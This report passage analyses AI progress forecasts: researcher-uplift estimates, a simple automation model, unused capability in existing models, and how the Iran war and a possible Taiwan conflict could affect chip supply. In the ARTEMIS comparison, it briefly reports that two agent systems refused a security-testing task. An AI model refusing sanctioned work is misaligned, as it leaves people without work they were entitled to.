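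Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. The simplest economic model then gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

where the exponent is the share of time that went to coding. The result hardly changes with how well extra code can replace other research work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers now code for only a sixth of their time, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce so much, and they use the hours they save elsewhere. If it replaces other work easily, they code nearly all day and only about 4 times as fast. Uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine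 code more than important code.

This argument is weakest in assuming that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and researcher uplift to about 2. Employees may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is 2.5, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

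Because research also needs compute, Kwa converts researcher uplift into research speed with a rule suggested by Greenblatt, in which speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how well AI labour could replace missing chips. Compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research speed by about 1.6. On Kokotajlo's August medians, coding uplift would rise from 2 to 6.3 in a year. If AI sped up every part of research that much, research would become 1.9 times as fast, more than enough to make up for a year without new chips. If it sped up only coding, and coding is half the work, research would become 1.4 times as fast, too little to make up for the missing chips. The case for resilience therefore depends largely on AI getting better at the rest of the work, including research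 taste. Even then, the company could not do the larger training runs that new chips would have allowed.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa had already built a smaller alternative to the AI Futures Model in February 2026, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It drops time horizons and research taste, and its two main equations are:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

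f = 1 / (1 + (K / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is human research labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The first equation resembles the one Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, with labour added. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour. At 90% it gets 10 times as much, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. The exponent α measures how much labour helps, ζ measures how much compute helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder.

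The second equation calculates automation, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from effective compute, C × S. K is the level of effective compute at which that share is half, and v is the steepness of the curve. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Repeated increases by the same factor raise it to 88%, 95% and then 98%. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 such increases.

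As a rough example, suppose each step takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute. In Kwa's model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 4.6 steps would take 5.4 years. Kwa's simulations start in January 2026 with AI able to do 25% to 50% of tasks, and in the median run automation reaches 99% in 2032.

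Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that push the date back. First, capability growth has no built-in acceleration, which the AI Futures Model allows for time horizons. Second, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. Third, extra work on an automated task can't make up for a shortage of human work on another task. Most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The dates are most sensitive to how quickly improvements get harder and how much capability each step of automation takes, and both would have to be unfavourable to delay the result beyond 2036.

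From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His definition of a wall includes slower growth in compute and human labour from about 2030, so his claim doesn't cover a lasting fall in investment. The model also assumes growth that requires money, with compute increasing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 (about 18-fold in three years) and research staff doubling every year over the same period.

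This model also depends on compute more than its title suggests. Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. With values near the middle of his ranges, going from 50% to 90% automation makes research output 1.4 times as large, while one year of compute growth makes it 1.9 times as large. METR's note reports that labour's share has little effect on the dates because labour and compute both grow quickly, but that wouldn't hold if compute stopped growing. In the rough example, a compute freeze would lengthen the 5.4 years to 8.6 even if software kept improving fivefold a year. Software would probably improve more slowly than that, because research output depends so heavily on compute.

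Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, and most of its parameters are educated guesses. It is almost impossible to test on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### What the models may leave out

A model of automated research can leave out a step that turns out to be slow. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model did not account for a company having to train a new AI system before it benefits from better software. Adding this step lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

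The forecasters use their own judgement to allow for unknown problems of this kind. Lifland moved his August dates later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and good training data may be harder to produce than better algorithms. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he cut to 60% and 80%. One of his worries is that AI's reasoning and alignment (whether it does what its developents intend) may improve more slowly than its technical skill, so that uplift stops following its trend. Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment because he knew of no argument strong enough to move him far from the model. The November update suggests that the August model's largest error so far was to predict too little acceleration, so allowing for unknowns doesn't always mean choosing later dates.

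One reader of the August update questioned the link between uplift and the milestone, because speeding up a programmer, by however much, doesn't show that AI can work without one. Someone replied that they expected AI to take over coding work gradually until none was left for people, which would make uplift a fair proxy. Another comment was that the best coders might pass an uplift of 32 before any manager was ready to do without them.

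A more serious problem for this view is that the recent acceleration happened while chips were plentiful. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in experiment compute probably helped cause the acceleration. If so, some of the speedup that seems to come from AI labour would disappear in a chip shortage. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research need not lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because data from other fields may be hard to collect.

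Davidson is more favourable to the view and thinks a speed-up of about twofold from extra labour rules out the strictest claims that research can't go faster without more compute. But he still thinks compute could plausibly limit progress a little later. He also says many useful algorithms may only emerge at larger training scales. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips might never find them, however good its AI researchers are.

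## The view that existing models already hold much unused ability

On the third view, AI in use would keep getting more capable for some time even if every AI company stopped training larger models tomorrow, because nobody has yet found out everything existing models can do.

### Three claims under one name

People use "latent capability" and "capability overhang" for different kinds of unused ability. A model that fails a tax question in a chat window may get it right, with no change to its network, once it can search the tax code and compare ten drafts. It may fail another question in every set-up until its developer trains it on a few thousand solved cases. And it may already be able to answer other questions that nobody in the accounts department has thought to ask.

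A score alone makes it hard to tell whether a model has a hidden ability or lacks it, because the two cases can look identical before further training, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). They differ in what it takes to raise the score. A hidden ability may surface with very little data and compute, while teaching a new one requires information the model never had. Scores also depend on the test set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the set-up is really a claim about the set-up.

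OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Among subscribers to the same plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. Of active users of the paid business version, 14% had never tried reasoning. These figures measure how much people use reasoning, not how much they benefit from it, and they come from the company selling the product. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspected that talk of an overhang was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked clear product-market fit.

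Adoption affects timelines only indirectly, through the revenue that helps pay for chips. The rest of the argument is about better set-ups and further training.

### Ways to get more from a trained model, and their costs

Prompting is the cheapest way to draw out a model's unused ability. A user adds a few solved examples or tells the model to reason step by step, and pays only for the extra text.

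Tools and agent software take more work. A model with a calculator or a web browser no longer has to rely on memory. Agent software, often called a scaffold, breaks a job into parts, stores notes and passes results between copies of a model or between different models. In *Import AI 438*, Clark compares a scaffold to a management structure and concludes that today's systems are more powerful than they appear. His example is ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS beat other agent software at finding security holes in a university network, although two of the others refused the task.

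Repeated attempts help if there is a way to pick out the correct ones. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. The user gets nearly all of that benefit if a program can test the answers, but otherwise may not be able to tell the right answer from the 18 or so wrong ones. Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than this.

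Longer reasoning substitutes inference compute for training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the simple assumption that doubling one makes up for halving the other. On that assumption, if training compute stayed flat for two years instead of growing fourfold a year, matching the models that would otherwise have been trained would take 16 times as much inference compute per question. A laboratory could supply that much for a few hard research problems, but hardly for hundreds of millions of customers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gains from more tokens are substantial but vary sharply between benchmarks and level off. Inference also needs chips, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that for frontier models it often takes more compute than training does.

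Post-training changes the model itself and can achieve much more. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first large training run (pretraining) and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either and scores 137. Better pretraining therefore seems to have added about 10 points and reinforcement learning about 22. OpenAI doesn't disclose which of its models were built from which, so other changes may have contributed. However, AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* also guesses that the company made its reasoning models by training existing base models further.

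According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, the company used another order of magnitude of training compute on reinforcement learning to develop o3. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and takes this as proof that frontier capability no longer requires massive spending on pretraining. Even if that is true, OpenAI had scaled up post-training, which also takes chips. It is doubtful whether training on that scale still counts as bringing out an ability the model already had.

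### Compute-equivalent gain

A better score on a maths test and a better score on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Their method has four steps:

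1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The paper includes no new experiments and uses scores from other papers. Often these scores showed only that a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which gives a minimum for the gain from the enhancement.

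One of their cases tests models on math word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy trained further to judge solutions chose the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had no judge and took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was above 26. The judge trained on 7,500 problems × 100 solutions × 200 tokens, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

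Each answer from the small model and its judge takes nearly eight times as much compute as an answer from the large model. Writing and judging 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one, while the large model takes only about 26 times as much compute to run as the small one. If a token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, as is usually assumed, the savings on training would be gone after about 650 million problems. A laboratory with a few thousand important problems would use far less compute overall with the small model, including training.

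The table gives some of the other results.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting: step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent software that tries out code and learns from failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
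| Selection: a judge chooses from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. But the gains were often narrow. For example, the model with tools did no better at translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Training on a stronger model's explanations can help a company catch up, but it can't improve the best model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

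Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. A high compute-equivalent gain may just mean that extra training compute does little for that test. Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers, for instance, was estimated to be equivalent to 1,700 times the compute on one maths benchmark, and they called some of the estimates in that set implausibly high. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method does best. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later extended the measure so that a method's gain can change with the amount of compute.

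Multiplying the gains from tools (20×), step-by-step reasoning (9×) and a judge (26×) would give 4,680×, but Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns when several methods improve the same task. They had too little data to say how strong this effect is or whether the combined gain has a ceiling, and the total amount of unused ability depends on both.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such enhancements triple efficiency each year. Combined with larger training runs and better training algorithms, the paper puts the total gain at more than 30-fold a year. If the enhancements kept their pace while everything else stopped, a year's worth of normal progress would take about three years. However, most of the enhancements behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023, when more easy gains remained.

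### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. Inference gains come from more computation per task, and systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and specialised fine-tuning. Asset gains come from connecting a model to things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or military hardware. They expect further gains from robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and interactions among many AI systems.

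The asset gain is the main addition to the earlier work, because no developer can measure it before releasing a model. It is also the least certain gain. Goemans and colleagues illustrate its possible size with a finding by Davidson and colleagues that special datasets can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. But Davidson and colleagues themselves doubted estimates that large in their 2023 paper.

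They also explain why the amount of unused ability changes over time. Scaling up inference did little for early models, but reinforcement learning later made it effective. Simple tools and prompts are now widely used and add less to strong models than to weak ones, while complex agent systems may add more. Each new generation of models can therefore exhaust one source of unused ability and create another. Once someone publishes how to build a good scaffold, anyone can copy it and benefit, including companies that can't afford a frontier training run.

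Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. They note that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people could still gain access to dangerous abilities even if that limit stayed the same, which is a reasonable answer for a paper about regulation. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI will first reach a new capability needs to know how far scaffolds can extend what the best models can do, and the paper gives examples of this but no estimate.

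### Would waiting for a new model be better?

The main counter-argument is that companies have little reason to work on old models. If time horizons double every four months, a new model released in six months would have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A team that spends those months improving the set-up of an old model has to beat that gain, and the new model may not need most of what the team built. Sceptics also argue that if no amount of prompting and tools could bring last year's best model up to the level of today's best, most of the year's progress came from training.

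This comparison depends on new models arriving quickly. If a shock lengthened the doubling time to 12 months, six months of waiting would multiply time horizons by only 1.4, and much of the work on existing models that is pointless today would be worth doing. The counter-argument is good evidence that the unused ability is not worth exploiting at the current pace, but weaker evidence that there is little of it, because few people have spent long on models that were about to become obsolete.

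A stronger reason for doubt is that companies have already drawn out much of the ability that was easy to reach. They do a great deal of reinforcement learning on coding and maths, where a program can mark the answers, and the best models already reason at length. Any large unused ability is therefore more likely to be in messy work with no clear right answer, where ability is also harder to train and measure.

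Existing models may lack some abilities altogether. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel rejected the claim that even if all AI progress stopped, AI would transform the economy more than the internet did. In a discussion of continual learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he argued that large firms hadn't rebuilt their work around AI because models lacked some fundamental capabilities, which made it hard to get humanlike labour out of them. Models have improved enormously since then, so his judgement of what they could do is out of date, but if a model does lack an ability, better prompts won't supply it.

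Defenders of the view can point to reasoning models. Before o1, few GPT-4o users could have named the method that would add so much to models with the same pretraining loss, so the lack of an obvious next method is weak evidence that none exists. But companies needed large amounts of compute to get those gains, and they have now achieved much of what the method can add.

### What the reserve would do in a shock

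If this view is right, halting the training of larger models would have little visible effect at first. Companies would move staff and chips to work on their existing models, and the easiest gains would come early. In a hypothetical case, the unused ability might equal ten months of normal progress.

| Months since the halt | Progress drawn from the reserve, in months | Delay with the reserve | Delay without it |
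|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 24 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 36 | 10 | 26 | 36 |

By the third year of the halt, AI would have stopped improving, but a forecaster who looked only at benchmark scores after six months would conclude that the halt hardly mattered.

The debate over a voluntary limit on pretraining involves the same substitution. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories under such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better ways to train. A company that couldn't pay for a larger training run would have the same incentive.

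How much of this unused ability a company could reach would depend on whether it had lost funding or working chips. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, the company could still use its existing chips for long reasoning, repeated attempts and some reinforcement learning. If a war or a power shortage shut those chips down, it would have to rely on better prompts and tools, which need little extra compute. In either case, new unused ability would build up slowly without the larger base models that might make further gains possible.

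## The view that forecasts neglect war, and the cases of Hormuz and Taiwan

Most of the models described so far project chips, staff and revenue from past trends or company plans. The fourth view is that a war could break those trends, and that such a war is likely enough before advanced AI arrives that forecasters should quantify the risk.

### The case for counting war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this argument about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than modern AI, and China could attack before the Chinese or US government pays much attention to advanced AI. It is building barges for landing troops and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces are supposed to be able to invade by 2027, though that doesn't mean they will. AI forecasts that include an attack usually treat it as a move in the AI race. In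 the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, for example, China's leaders consider an invasion or a blockade only because the United States has so much more compute.

The post quotes odds of 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030, from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The post gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so the odds date from between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The post's author thought the 22% was a bit high. The two figures imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the risk is the same now, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 has fallen to about 11%, because part of the period has passed without one. The chance before 2030 is then about 28%. These markets probably don't count blockades, which could also stop chip exports. Other markets gave higher odds of a more limited conflict.

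The risk of an invasion of Taiwan matters more the later advanced AI would otherwise arrive. At 10% a year, the chance of an invasion is about 9% before November 2027, which was Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder, and about 28% before January 2030, which was Lifland's. Both forecasters have since moved their medians earlier, which weakens the argument somewhat. The post concedes that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

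The risk of war may also depend on AI progress. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, agree that China's motives are mainly political but argue that AI adds another. Taiwan's chip industry used to protect the island, because China needed its products too. Now that American export controls keep the best chips out of China, China would lose less if the plants stopped, and the United States would lose more. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, they might attack to slow it down, preferably before it could make enough chips at home. If this is right, faster AI progress makes war more likely, so forecasters can't treat the two as independent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for China to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the possibility that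 Beijing thinks predictions of general AI are overblown.

According to the post, forecasters can leave wars out of their models as long as they say so and estimate how likely a war is. The AI Futures Project now says that it assumes unhindered work, but readers who want an unconditional forecast still have to estimate the probability of war themselves.

### The war that did happen

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined how a closure lasting many more months could affect AI. It focused on compute, because the war was much less likely to disrupt the supply of researchers or data.

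| Part of the compute supply | Risk of disruption in a long war | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plants in East Asia | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf states | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf states | High | Medium to high |

The low rating for chip plants seems odd, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, needs a great deal of electricity, and Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its power from gas imported by ship. Before the war, a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passed through Hormuz. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. American prices hardly moved because the country's export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more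 of its gas.

TSMC's profits are large enough to absorb a steep rise in electricity prices. The company used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's electricity, but Epoch AI estimates that this cost about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. Suppose Nvidia sells an AI chip for $40,000 and pays $10,000 of that to TSMC, which spends $5,000 making it. TSMC's electricity for that chip costs less than $300. If power prices doubled, the extra cost would be less than 1% of what the customer pays. Prices would have to rise to about 18 times their original level to eliminate TSMC's $5,000 profit, and Nvidia makes another $30,000 of gross profit on the chip. By comparison, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could almost quadruple the price of gas in Europe.

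Chipmakers' high margins help them afford electricity only while there is some to buy. In a severe enough shortage, the government of Taiwan or South Korea would decide who got it. Epoch AI expected both governments to cut off other businesses before chip plants, and Taiwan said that a major gas exporter had promised to supply it.

Helium was a more direct threat. Chip plants use it to cool silicon wafers and as an inert gas, and the Gulf, mainly Qatar, produces about a third of the world's supply. Chipmaking uses about 24% of the world total. If all Gulf helium disappeared and chipmakers kept using as much as before, everyone else, including hospitals with MRI machines, would have to cut consumption by more than 40%. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to be able to outbid them, but was less confident about this than about electricity. Taiwan was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its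 rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

By July, the United States had become the main supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Buyers had therefore found at least a partial replacement. But China temporarily stopped exporting helium that same month, according to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026). In October, VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026) described a severe shortage that threatened to interrupt AI chip production.

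It was still only a threat almost eight months into the war. Other materials followed a similar pattern. Chiang (2026), in *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*, found that a shortage of crude oil had raised input costs in July, but found no direct shortage of semiconductors. Epoch AI's judgement on chip plants therefore seems to have held, though the helium shortage has lasted long enough to leave some doubt.

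Data centres are less protected from higher electricity prices than chip plants because electricity is a larger part of their costs. Power for one H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while the chip can earn over $15,000 a year in rent, so an owner who has already paid for the building and the chips would keep running them even if power became several times as expensive. But Epoch AI thought a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could end some planned projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of small cloud companies with weak finances. Some of that construction might eventually move to the United States, where gas was still cheap.

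### The Gulf since April

The war went on much longer than the April ceasefire had suggested. The United States and Iran reached an agreement in June, but it broke down. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) described traffic through the strait in mid-August as close to a standstill. In early December, crossings visible by transponder were at 6% of their pre-war level of about 138 ships a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

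Counts of visible ships understate Gulf oil exports because many tankers sail with their transponders off. Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) put shipments from seven Gulf producers, excluding Iran, at 18.4 million barrels a day for most of that month, more than 83% of the pre-war average. Other tankers move under naval escort or shuttle oil between ships, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The risk is considerable, since at least 18 crude oil tankers came under attack in November alone.

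The recovery in oil exports matters because Epoch AI had considered Gulf investment the most important direct link between the war and AI. Gulf investors had reportedly invested or promised to invest about $300 billion in AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for more. Epoch AI reasoned that without oil revenue the Gulf states would have less to invest. When it wrote, pipelines bypassing the strait carried just over 5 million barrels a day, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through the strait.

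Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of their governments, kept investing despite the war. They committed nearly $54 billion in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half, according to *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026). In October, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reported a forecast of $136 billion for the whole year, which would be the second-highest annual total ever, with nearly half going to the United States. These figures cover every industry, so AI's share could have fallen, and reaching the forecast would require about 50% more investment in the second half than in the first. Even so, Epoch AI seems to have been too pessimistic about Gulf capital. A shortfall would have hurt some companies more than the industry as a whole, since Gulf investment in AI amounted to tens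 of billions of dollars a year, while Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

The war did more harm to data centres in the Gulf. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of an AI campus near Abu Dhabi that will supply OpenAI with computing power. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Emirati officials have been rethinking the whole 5-gigawatt project. They will probably build it across the country instead of on one site, and are considering putting some buildings underground and protecting them with interceptors against drones and missiles.

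Construction of the 1-gigawatt first phase is continuing, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going to plan, but Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, is also going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Epoch AI had thought cancellations possible, but so far the war has mainly led to redesigns and higher security costs. Cancellations might have had only a limited effect worldwide anyway, because Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

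Meanwhile METR's time horizons were growing faster than ever. That is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because companies could train their 2026 models largely on chips they already had or had ordered before the war. Still, ignoring the Iran war would have made forecasts only slightly less accurate so far. The argument that forecasts neglect war therefore has to show both that a war is likely and that it would cut off something AI companies can't replace with money.

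### What a war over Taiwan would remove

During the Iran war, some gas and helium were still for sale, and chipmakers' high margins helped them outbid other buyers. If TSMC's plants stopped working, Nvidia would have very few chips to sell, even to an AI company offering ten times the usual price, because no other manufacturer has spare plants that can make them.

Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre from around 2023, put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at nearly 90%. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that TSMC's operations in Taiwan handle nearly all leading-edge chip fabrication and packaging (assembling finished pieces of silicon into a working product). Two of the three main memory manufacturers are in South Korea, so a war confined to the area around Taiwan could leave much of the memory supply for AI chips intact.

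TSMC's plant in Arizona is the main alternative. It opened in late 2024 and in 2025 began making 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia. TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to further American plants, packaging and research. However, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in August 2025 that chips from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

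A blockade of Taiwan could do much of the same damage even if no factory were hit. Taiwan's gas arrives by sea. If tankers couldn't reach the island, TSMC's ability to pay for gas would be little help, and the power cuts that Epoch AI considered unlikely during the Iran war would become much more likely.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that in an invasion, one side or the other would probably destroy many of the plants. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would demolish them itself. Threatening to do so probably wouldn't deter China, because China cares more about the island than its chips, and actually doing it could damage Taiwanese morale and weaken America's reasons to help. They consider sabotage of a few key machines more credible. The equipment is delicate, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which might not run for even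 a day without skilled staff. To keep captured plants working, China would need both TSMC's engineers and its foreign suppliers to cooperate, and neither group seems likely to. If both did, China would gain a huge supply of advanced chips and cut off its rival.

### How long recovery would take

Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. The Taiwan post cites a report that estimates other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts global microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The estimates may differ so much partly because the first is about matching TSMC's technology and the second is about production volume. A rival could learn to make equally good chips long before global production recovered. New plants also need machinery, materials and engineers, and much of the expertise is in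 Taiwan.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that 20 months is optimistic for replacing lost volume. The company announced its first plant there in 2020 and opened it in late 2024, even though its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers were available throughout. After a war, governments would be in much more of a hurry, but they would also be short of people who had built such plants before. Still, 15 years seems long for an industry that could expect almost unlimited money, desperate customers, and help from TSMC staff already abroad.

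Suppose Taiwan makes 90% of the new chips for the imaginary industry described earlier, which has 1 million H100-equivalents and normally grows 2.3-fold a year. Even on the shorter estimate, with all of that production stopped for 20 months and plants elsewhere continuing at last year's rate, the industry would end up with about 1.1 million instead of 4 million. If growth then returned to its old rate, the industry would remain about 19 months behind. If recovery took five years, it would have about 1.3 million instead of 64 million, though its normal growth might well have slowed by then for other reasons.

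### Who would keep the lead

A war over Taiwan would reduce everyone's supply of new chips, but the United States would start with more chips than China. China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute, and a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China and lead to a crackdown on smuggling. The Taiwan post therefore suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, although its author is quite uncertain.

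The longer the war interrupted chip supply, the more the advantage would shift from the country that already owned more chips to the one that could expand production faster. China's domestic plants are less advanced, but most would probably keep working unless they were bombed. The United States would have Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant, whose output might be of limited use without packaging in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see a war as a chance for China to catch up or pull ahead while the United States still depends on Taiwan.

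China might gain most from a crisis that ended in a deal. It could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to back down in return for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. According to the Taiwan post, an American government that didn't expect advanced AI soon might not consider this a major concession, and might even welcome the new market for American companies. Global chip production could then recover quickly, with more of it going to China than before.

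### Could conflict speed AI up?

War can also loosen the limits on spending. A government that considered AI decisive would pay for data centres without expecting a profit, and could overrule local objections to building them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that American officials and advisers already talk about AI in the language of the nuclear arms race, and that influential proposals call for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort. During this rivalry, American companies have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, though they also had commercial reasons. In a war, leaders on either side might start secret state programmes, which would leave little room for safety research or international coordination, according to the Taiwan post.

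A government could even speed up training without any new chips. A frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips, so a government that gathered 25% in one programme could train a model with ten times as much compute, an increase that would take about a year and a half at the recent rate of growth. It would have to take those chips from paying customers and other laboratories and connect machines in many places, but a government at war might be willing to do both.

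However, it could do this only once, because another tenfold increase would need more than all the chips in the world, and TSMC's plants would no longer be supplying new ones. Public money could also pay for less efficient hardware. Yadav and Reason estimated that training a leading model on older chips, such as those from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, would cost up to 10 to 20 times as much. A government might pay that for one important model, but the plants that make older chips would also have to supply weapons, cars and phones. Secrecy could slow research too, since companies now learn a good deal from one another's publications and former employees.

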